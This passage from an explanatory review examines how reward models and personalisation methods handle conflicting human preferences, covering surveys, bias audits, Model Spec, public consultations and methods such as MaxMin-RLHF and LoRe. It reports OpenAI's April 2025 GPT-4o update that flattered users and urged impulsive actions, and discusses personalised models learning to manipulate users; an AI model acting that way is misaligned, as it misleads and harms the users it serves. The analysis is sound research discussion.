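This is the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two options. Elle then compared the percentages with the actual answers of 60 demographic groups. A match of 1 means the percentages are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible. Because the answers are ordered, for instance from "a very good thing" to "a very bad thing", confusing neighbouring answers lowers the match less than confusing opposite ones.

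How well a reward model matched people's opinions depended mainly on the model. In a similar test with PRISM's participants, the overall match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 on Pew's questions. They best matched people in the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

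Elle takes the shared order as evidence that the models share social biases. But a reward model that favors no answer can also do well on this measure, so there is another possible explanation. Suppose a question has four ordered answers, and a group splits 40/30/20/10 among them.

| Reward model's scores | Percentages they imply | Match with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every answer | 25/25/25/25 | 0.83 |
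| Very high score for the group's favourite answer | 100/0/0/0 | 0.67 |

The indifferent model, which scores every answer equally, would match a group that split 28/26/24/22 even better, at 0.97. If the seven models all gave fairly even scores, they would all rank groups with evenly spread answers first, whatever those groups believed. Comparing each model with the indifferent one would show how much of their shared ranking comes from favoring the same answers.

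Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a trait to the prompt, such as the person's age, religion or political party. One version described the person, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third gave a survey question about the trait with its answer. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the extra text. Adding a sentence about the user was therefore not enough to make these models use the hidden context.

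### A 2026 audit of stereotypes

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, examined 27 reward models and similar systems, five of them in depth. One test follows a short description of a person with two possible continuations, one stereotypical and one that contradicts the stereotype. Leading models gave higher scores to the continuation that contradicted the stereotype for race and religion, but to the stereotypical one for gender and occupation. An average over all four categories could be near zero and make the models look neutral.

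Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not reliably predict these results. Across 24 models, the scores correlated at 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and at −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. With so few models, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect higher-scoring models to show less gender bias.

The audit also shows that a test's wording can easily create an apparent opinion. In one task, the reward model had to score the morally acceptable action higher than the unacceptable one. On properly matched pairs, the model with the best RewardBench score was right 39% of the time with the original prompt and 99.6% of the time with a prompt that spelled out the task. Ghazaryan and Dönmez could detect this problem because the task had correct answers, but a similar error on an opinion question, which has none, could be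 mistaken for a point of view. Elle found that the rankings of answers held up across different formats, but checked this on only one survey question.

### Possible causes of an assistant's opinions

Suppose an assistant declines to say whether abortion should be legal. It may have learned this from its pretraining data, the text it was trained on before fine-tuning, or from example conversations in which another model declined. The raters may have preferred balanced responses, or followed instructions to choose them regardless of their own views. The developer may also have a written policy against taking sides. The assistant's response looks the same in each case, so a survey of its opinions can't identify the cause. To find it, researchers have to change one part of training and keep the others fixed.

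Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced value differences between reward models to pretraining. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every entry in the models' vocabularies as an answer. Earlier work with the same method had compared two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before fine-tuning.

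The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. These results come from one-word answers and one pair of values, so the amount of data needed for a whole assistant could be quite different. But they show that two developers could have the same raters compare the same responses and still end up with different rewards. The starting model also influences the policy directly, because the usual penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

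Political leanings may also begin in pretraining, though the evidence is weaker. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to classify samples of the training text behind three open model families. In the pretraining data, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In two datasets used later in training one model, OLMo 3, the ratios were 6.3 and 4.5, although those datasets contained less political text overall. On eight policy issues, the positions in the data had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' positions.

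Ceron and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the data caused the positions. The four pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another on the same issues, so a model's positions would correlate strongly even with text it had never seen, if that text came from a similar mix of sources. A more informative finding is that OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before the later training began. At least in that model, the lean can't have come from the people or models that supplied preferences.

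Example conversations can also pass on opinions to the models trained on them. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% supported the topic under discussion. Each model moved toward the stance most common in its training data. A developer who trains on WildChat may therefore inherit OpenAI's decisions about when a chatbot should avoid taking a side.

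The table compares these results with two others. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from men or from women. Bhatia and colleagues applied two training methods to a single set of comparisons, which was made to favour supportive answers. PPO is the reinforcement learning method used in traditional RLHF.

| What differed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama or Gemma as the base model | Comparisons and settings | Higher scores for "freedom" or for "love" |
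| WildChat or Alpaca | Base model | Neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 or 1 points |
| Women's or men's ratings | Number of ratings, pool of responses | Toxicity differed by 3.4 points |
| PPO or DPO | Comparisons and starting model | Supportive answers about immigration rose by 0 or 53 points |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the causes by importance. But several of these choices can change a model's values even if the raters stay the same, so an assistant whose opinions differ from the public's may still have had representative raters.

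The effects of instructions and written policies are the hardest to separate from the effects of rater selection. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes that draft as guidelines for the people who rate responses. A rater who faithfully follows such guidelines records the company's preference. Replacing that rater with a more typical user would change little if the new rater followed the same guidelines.

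### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

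OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's responses, as well as newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

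A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can respond frankly or flatter the user. The main reward gives the frank response a lead of 0.6, while the reward based on thumbs gives the flattering one a lead of 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, the frank response's overall lead is

(1 − w) × 0.6 − w × 0.9 = 0.6 − 1.5w

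The frank response scores higher when w is below 40%. Above that, training favours flattery, although neither reward has changed. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases for behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

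Users choose whether to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the clicks can misrepresent what most users think. Suppose 1,000 users receive a flattering response, which 300 love and 700 mildly dislike. If 10% of the first group click thumbs-up and 2% of the second click thumbs-down, the response gets 30 positive clicks and 14 negative ones. The feedback is 68% positive, although 70% of users disliked the response. Each click also rates only one response, so it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a franker one.

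OpenAI's accounts of the episode don't establish that unrepresentative feedback made the model worse. They give no figures on who submitted thumbs ratings or how those people differed from other users. In two respects, the data was more representative of users than most preference data is, since the raters were real users and the prompts were their own. The trial also measured more than thumbs ratings, including side-by-side comparisons and how much people used the model, and its results were positive as well. Many ordinary users probably enjoyed the flattery at first. If so, even a perfectly representative sample of immediate reactions would have favored it.

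The case also can't isolate the effect of thumbs data, because OpenAI made several changes at once and has not published results for a version without the new reward. It is even weaker evidence about whether a single reward function can serve people who disagree. Perhaps some users wanted a flattering assistant and others didn't, in which case different users need different responses. Or perhaps most people liked flattery for a day and would have regretted it after a month, in which case developers need to ask the same users again later. OpenAI planned to address both possibilities by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction and offering more ways to personalise ChatGPT.

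### Written rules

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update, so a written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. But without one, a developer who relies on users' approval has no stated reason to treat a popular response as a mistake.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the Spec handles conflicting wishes. Hard rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb, apply whatever the user or app developer wants. Defaults apply until somebody asks for something else. For example, a user who wants ChatGPT to roast them can generally override the default against abuse. The model can adjust its tone and style from context, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only after an explicit instruction. Within safety limits, users can also change a response's level of detail and even its point of view.

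Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve them. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and the company also considers public comments. People can read a rule in the spec and object to it, whereas the compromise between conflicting preferences is hard to find in a reward model fitted to pooled choices. But employees still decide which preferences become hard rules, which become defaults and which are left out.

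All users start from the same defaults, except that users under 18 have additional safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. Training can lag behind new rules, and a model can learn to give the right responses for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### AI-generated feedback

Developers can also have an AI model compare responses according to written rules. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model used a list of principles, called a constitution, to judge which of two responses was less harmful, and its choices replaced human raters' judgments of harmfulness. This is cheaper than hiring people and makes the standard explicit, but it adds other people's views only if the developer asks them to help write the principles.

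An AI judge applies one reading of the rules to every comparison. This doesn't settle disagreements between people, but it can make the resulting data look much more unanimous than the users are. Different readers could also apply some rules in very different ways. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI built an AI judge to rank responses according to the Model Spec, and it warns that the results depend on which model does the ranking. Christian and colleagues' findings give a reason to take this warning seriously, since their reward models had different values even after training on identical data.

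### Public consultation

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on its own constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of stereotypes and was about as capable as the other. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude models.

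The project selected principles with support across different groups of voters. This is a sensible way to write one constitution for everyone, but it leaves out the proposals that divided people most. The constitution therefore contains little guidance on what to do when users want opposite things.

OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries for its 2025 project, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably disagree, ranking four responses for each and explaining their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to cover different realistic opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. As in Zhang and colleagues' survey, this let people choose something a model might not normally write.

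OpenAI compared participants' rankings with its AI judge's and found that they agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. Suppose that on every comparison, the same 80 of 100 people take one side and the other 20 take the opposite side. A judge that always sides with the 80 will agree with participants 80% of the time on average, and no single ranking can do better. But if all 100 people agree with one another, the same figure means the judge contradicts everyone on a fifth of the comparisons. The company could fix this by rewriting the rules, but when people are split, a rewrite that satisfied the 20 would disappoint the 80.

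Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected some as impractical or contrary to its principles. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. Participants judged each prompt separately, without considering wider risks such as large-scale political manipulation, which OpenAI weighed in its internal review.

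OpenAI's 2025 project concentrated on preferences that participants shared, so it also did more to improve a common default than to serve people who disagree with it. The resulting changes went into a single set of defaults. OpenAI acknowledged that one set of behaviours will probably never suit everyone, and wrote that later work could define several sets of defaults for different perspectives.

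### Settings that users control

The remaining option is to let each user change the default. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions about how it should respond, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI said that users would also be able to choose from several default personalities. Developers don't have to consult anyone in advance, because each user decides for themselves whether they want, for example, two blunt sentences or a warm explanation.

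Settings also address part of the mathematical problem with a single reward. An instruction such as "be brief" becomes part of the model's input. If the reward model receives it too, the preference is no longer hidden context, and the same response can score highly for one user and poorly for another. A single reward function can then serve both users if it takes such instructions into account, but the reward models tested in RMGAP often failed to do so.

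An explicit request for brevity is also much easier to use than the demographic descriptions in Elle's experiments, because knowing that someone is 70 or Catholic doesn't tell you how long a response they want. Settings therefore work best for preferences that people can put into words, and are less useful to someone who can recognise a good response but couldn't describe it beforehand.

People who never change a setting still get the default. Those who do can't override the hard rules, so when people disagree about what the assistant should refuse to do for any user, the company decides. Even a tone setting may give users the flattery that OpenAI removed in 2025. Avoiding sycophancy is a default in the Model Spec, and the company has to decide how far a user's request for praise should override it.

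## Tests of several reward functions in place of one

When users can't describe the responses they want, developers can instead learn from their choices and fit a separate reward function for each group or person. The dataset must link every choice to the rater who made it, as PRISM and Community Alignment do.

### Rewards for groups

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced the best-known group method, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. They start with a theorem about what a group loses when a developer trains the policy on everyone's pooled choices. The loss is the gap between that policy and the best policy for the group, judged by the group's own reward minus the usual penalty for distance from the starting model. It is at least

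constant × distinctiveness × (1 − group's share of raters) / β²

Distinctiveness measures how far the group's preferences are from everyone else's, and β is the strength of the penalty. Shrinking a group from half of raters to a tenth raises the bound by 80%, but shrinking it further to a hundredth adds only another 10%. Halving β quadruples the bound, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further towards the pooled reward.

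If groups have different ideal policies, no method that gives everyone the same policy can satisfy them all. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single rewards, but it also applies to Nash learning from human feedback and to their own MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

MaxMin-RLHF begins by sorting raters into groups based on their choices, which doesn't require knowing their ages or religions. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Each rater joins the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to that rater's choices combined. If one model gives each of a rater's five choices an 80% chance and another gives each a 50% chance, the combined probabilities are 33% and 3%, so the rater joins the first model's group. The developer then refits each reward model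 to its own group's choices, reassigns the raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

During policy training, the developer repeatedly calculates each group's average reward and updates the policy to raise the lowest one. However, which group looks worst off depends partly on the zero point of each group's reward scale, and people's choices between responses can't determine that zero point.

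The main experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated 60 raters in two groups, A and B, which had different instructions about what to prefer. The sorting procedure put every rater in the right group after four rounds. For 50 prompts, GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' responses with the starting model's.

| Method | Raters in group A for each one in B | Win rate by A's standard | Win rate by B's standard |
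|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 1 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward | 10 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 1 | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When group A had ten raters for each one in group B, training with the single reward made responses worse for group B than no training. MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups, but its raters were evenly divided between them, so this test doesn't show that it protects a small group. In a smaller test with film reviews, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups.

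Small groups are a serious problem for MaxMin-RLHF. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (2026), published at the AAAI conference, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz repeated the film-review test with minorities of 1% to 20%. The minority's scores fell as its share shrank, and MaxMin-RLHF brought the groups near parity only when the minority's share was about 20%. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, the bound is about ten times as large as for a model trained on the whole dataset.

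Their alternative learns one set of features from everyone's comparisons and fits only the weights on those features separately for each group. If a model represents a response with 768 numbers, a separate reward for each group requires learning 768 weights from that group's own choices, while two shared features require only two. Policy training then favours the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

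Mukherjee and colleagues used formulas in place of raters. For film reviews, the majority's formula rewarded brevity, while the minority's mainly rewarded a positive tone but gave some weight to brevity. For school maths problems, both formulas gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority's favoured short answers and the minority's favoured detailed explanations. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths.

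| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On the maths task, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because a reward function trained on enough data from one group can learn preferences that the shared features leave out.

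### Rewards for individuals

Few people supply enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own. Most personalised reward models therefore use the same form as SharedRep-RLHF, with weights for each person:

reward for a user = (weight on feature 1 × feature 1) + (weight on feature 2 × feature 2) + …

*LoRe* (2025) learns the features and the existing users' weights together. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights. The features are usually unnamed patterns in a language model's internal representation, but an example with named features shows how the fitting works.

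Suppose the features are brevity and caution, each equal to 1 if a response has the quality and 0 if it doesn't. The average user's weights are −0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for caution, so this user mildly prefers longer responses with warnings. A new user compares four pairs of responses that differ only in length and picks the brief response three times. In a fifth pair, which differs only in caution, the user picks the response without warnings.

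The weight on brevity that best fits these five choices alone is ln 3, or about 1.10. The best weight on caution is minus infinity, because a more negative weight always fits the single choice about caution better. To avoid such extremes, the developer can subtract a penalty for each weight, such as half the squared distance from the average user's weight. The last column shows the predicted chance of preferring a brief response without warnings to a long one with them.

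| User | Weight on brevity | Weight on caution | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | −0.50 | 0.50 | 27% |
| New user | 0.25 | 0.00 | 56% |
| New user, if one choice of a brief response had gone the other way | −0.25 | 0.00 | 44% |

Five comparisons are enough to change which response the model predicts the user will prefer, but one different answer changes the prediction back. A stronger penalty would make the weights less sensitive to each choice by keeping them closer to the average. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which fits new users' weights in a similar way, uses a few dozen comparisons.

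The method also depends on having learned the right features. If no rater cared about caution, the raters' choices would contain no information about which responses are cautious. If all raters gave brevity and caution equal weight, a model could merge the two into one feature and still predict every choice. It would then fail to capture the preferences of a new user who wanted brief responses without warnings.

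Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a condition on user diversity, which Kang describes as necessary and sufficient for efficient learning. The users' weights must together cover every feature direction that could change which response is best for someone. When the condition holds, a simple learner that keeps collecting comparisons loses a limited amount of reward in total, however long it runs. Otherwise, the worst-case total loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

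The theorem covers a fixed set of users who all supply data, and it assumes a clear gap between each user's best response and the next best. Kang also claims that diversity determines how quickly a model can learn from a fixed dataset, but the theorem for that case doesn't list diversity among its assumptions. The simulations used only diverse users, so they don't test what happens without diversity.

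### Inferring preferences from examples

A model can infer what a person wants by reading their earlier choices alongside a new comparison, instead of fitting weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't do this correctly for everyone from choices alone. Its errors remain even with unlimited examples, because the curve relating preference strength to choice probability flattens for strong preferences, and the simplified model can't correct for this flattening for every new person.

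Sun and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of binary choices, but their proof covers only a network with a single simplified layer. Ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's weights from choices alone if the features are known and there are enough varied comparisons.

Their solution is to record how long each choice takes. In their model of decision-making, people choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and

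reward gap = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)

where a choice counts as +1 for one response and −1 for the other. In a test on simulated people unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69% to 88%. The gain was smaller in a real dataset of 42 people choosing between foods. With 16 earlier choices from new people, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5%, and with four, from 58.1% to 60.5%. Response times may be less informative for chatbot responses, because they also depend on how long the responses are and how fast the person reads.

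### Accuracy on real people's choices

A formatting error affected some of the early results for personalised reward models. The code released with LoRe formatted preferred responses as ordinary text but rejected ones as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) corrected the error, and LoRe's accuracy on unseen choices fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model it started from.

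Eldagla and colleagues' own method splits each user's weights into a shared average and a personal difference, which let them measure what each part adds. They tested it using only English-language data from 200 Community Alignment participants, with a median of 225 comparisons per person.

| Reward model | Accuracy on unseen choices |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, with no further training | 64% |
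| LoRe, with the error corrected | 61% |
| Shared weights only | 67% |
| Shared and personal weights | 67% |

Training on the participants' choices improved accuracy, but the whole gain came from preferences they shared. The personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point and didn't help even for people with over 250 comparisons. LoRe had mostly memorised its training data, predicting 99.5% of those choices correctly.

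On PRISM, the shared weights raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, and personal weights again did not reliably improve it further. In both datasets, weights fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than weights fitted to someone else.

The researchers also tested the method on 60 Community Alignment participants whose choices they had not used in training. With five comparisons from each person, the adapted rewards were 1.2 points less accurate than the shared reward. The gap shrank with more comparisons, but the adapted rewards never became more accurate than the shared one, even with 50.

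The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues altered PRISM's data so that two groups of users wanted opposite things, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. If the original users had disagreed that strongly and consistently, the method would have detected it with the same amount of data. It could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't represent.

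Users care less about a reward model's accuracy than about the responses they receive. For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned after two years to try four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, and another had further DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third, personalised version also learned a short code for each participant, and the fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

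| Version | Chosen first among four opening responses | Rating after conversation, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Training on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Pooled training provided about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalisation added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants also ranked the models after their conversations, and these rankings showed no statistically significant difference between personalised and pooled training. The written descriptions did worst, mainly because they led to shorter responses.

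Changes in taste over two years could have reduced the benefit of personalisation, but 92% of participants said the preferences they wrote down in 2023 still applied. The small amount of data may be a bigger limitation, since PRISM has an average of only about 45 ratings per person. PRISM's sample is also skewed, so the results may not apply to people with more unusual preferences.

Models that receive no information about the user do fairly well on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which judges responses by personal rubrics. The paper's explanation is that what most people want may predict a large part of what any one person wants. But even the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain, so a lot of personal variation remains unpredicted.

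### Simulated users

Personalisation looks much more effective when a computer supplies the preferences. Each row of the table uses a different measure, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Source of preferences | One reward or policy for everyone | Several rewards or a personalised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, win rate for group B | GPT-4 following instructions | 52% | 60% |
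| Eldagla and colleagues, accuracy on invented users | Formulas | 52% | 91% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, accuracy on Community Alignment | People | 67% | 67% |
| Kirk and colleagues, share of first choices in PRISM-X | People | 28.5% | 31.8% |

The simulated users had strong, consistent and often opposite preferences. In 37% of Eldagla and colleagues' response pairs, at least two simulated users preferred different responses, so no single reward function could fit every user. Such tests show that a method can recover differences between people, but they don't measure how large those differences are in practice.

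More realistic simulations can reproduce overall preferences but miss individual ones. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's background and stated values. Its rankings almost perfectly matched the models' overall popularity. But even after reading a participant's conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite of the four models only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

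The simulation also ranked pooled training slightly ahead of personalised training, reversing the small difference found with real users. A developer could therefore use simulated users to reject a method that most people dislike, but would need real users to find out whether personalisation suits the individuals it is meant for.

### The argument for personalised preferences

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. Suppose 60% of people share the majority's taste in each of directness, formality and level of detail. If these tastes are independent, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three.

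Gârbacea argues that personalisation would help people with unusual preferences without making responses worse for anyone else. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that no one would get worse responses. Expressive users preferred responses based on their profile 63% of the time, but users who gave little feedback preferred them only about 38% of the time. A personalised system can misjudge people, especially those it has little information about, so users need a way to turn personalisation off.

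To the objection that pooled training already works well enough, Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never tried anything better. That is a reasonable response to satisfaction surveys, but PRISM-X let people compare the alternatives directly and found only a small difference. Although better methods or more data could bring larger benefits, the results weaken the case for accepting serious risks to get personalisation now.

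Flattery is one of those risks, because a pooled reward includes the choices of people who dislike it, whereas a personal reward could learn that one user enjoys it. On a 10-point scale, an AI judge rated the fine-tuned models in PRISM-X 0.5 points more sycophantic and 0.6 points more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both traits. These figures combine personalised and pooled training, so they don't show that personalisation made flattery worse.

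A personalised model could also learn which arguments and emotional appeals work on a particular person, then gradually change what that person wants. Gârbacea replies that training everyone's model on the majority's preferences is also a form of manipulation, because it pushes people towards the same norms. Pooled training isn't neutral, but that doesn't make personalised persuasion any safer. It is more useful to adopt the proposed safeguards, which would let users see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them and have outside auditors test whether it manipulates people.

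Personalisation might also isolate people from other views. If a model learns that a user likes political answers from one side, it may stop presenting the other. Gârbacea would require models to present a minimum range of viewpoints whatever the user's preferences, and notes that many people don't want to be isolated in this way. Shared models can narrow debate too. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models was followed by a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

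Privacy is harder to reconcile with accuracy. A personalised system needs a record of each user's choices, and even harmless-looking preferences can reveal someone's politics, health or sexual orientation. Gârbacea recommends collecting as little data as possible and using techniques such as differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's contribution. Both measures leave less information for estimating a user's weights.

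People also care how a system learns about them. PRISM-X participants gave methods based on explicit feedback, such as scoring responses, an acceptability rating of 74 out of 100. Methods based on inferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53.

The shortage of data per person may be the best-supported practical objection. Gârbacea points to methods that need only a few examples, and *P-GenRM* (2026) uses three past choices. But such a method may still do worse than a shared reward, as Eldagla and colleagues found with five choices. Gârbacea's reply on computing requirements is stronger, because one system can already serve thousands of small model adjustments from a single graphics processor.

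### What should stay the same for everyone

Gârbacea would personalise a model's behaviour where it mainly affects the user, and keep it the same for everyone where it affects other people.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety information, content that harms others |

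In the earlier example, a developer could let users choose brevity but limit how far they can reduce caution. The user who disliked warnings would get shorter recipes, but the model would still mention a dangerous drug interaction.

These limits partly address the objection about harm to others, but they leave open who sets them. Gârbacea proposes transparent deliberation and a right to challenge decisions. Because the resulting rule would apply to everyone, the developer would again have to combine conflicting preferences.

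### Missing prompts and missing groups

Using several reward functions can reduce the effect of an unrepresentative pool of raters. For example, if older people make up 5% of raters but 20% of users, they can still have weights that differ from the younger majority's. But the features those weights apply to are still learned from the available comparisons, so personal weights can't make up for something the comparisons never covered.

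Suppose a user wants responses that draw on religious faith, but the only reward features are brevity and caution. If two responses are equally brief and cautious but only one mentions prayer, they receive the same reward whatever the weights. Further comparisons from this user can't help until the developer adds a new feature, which would require responses that differ in religious content and people willing to compare them.

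MaxMin-RLHF also misses groups that supplied no comparisons, since it can protect only the worst-off group it has found. It may merge a group with just a few raters into a larger one, because the developer fixes the number of groups in advance. SharedRep-RLHF needs less data from each group, but it can't fit weights for a group that supplied none.

Missing prompts cause a similar problem. A user who chooses brief recipes may want a long explanation of a medical diagnosis. If the dataset has no medical prompts, a personalised reward model may wrongly apply that user's preference for brevity to medical answers. It may also have learned nothing about what makes a medical answer accurate, which matters to every user.

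New kinds of prompts don't always cause such failures. PRISM-X included conversations about emotional wellbeing, which was not a set topic in the original dataset, and the fine-tuned models kept their advantage there. Because the participants were the same people as before and nearly all the original text was in English, this result is weak evidence about how the models would serve new users in Swahili.
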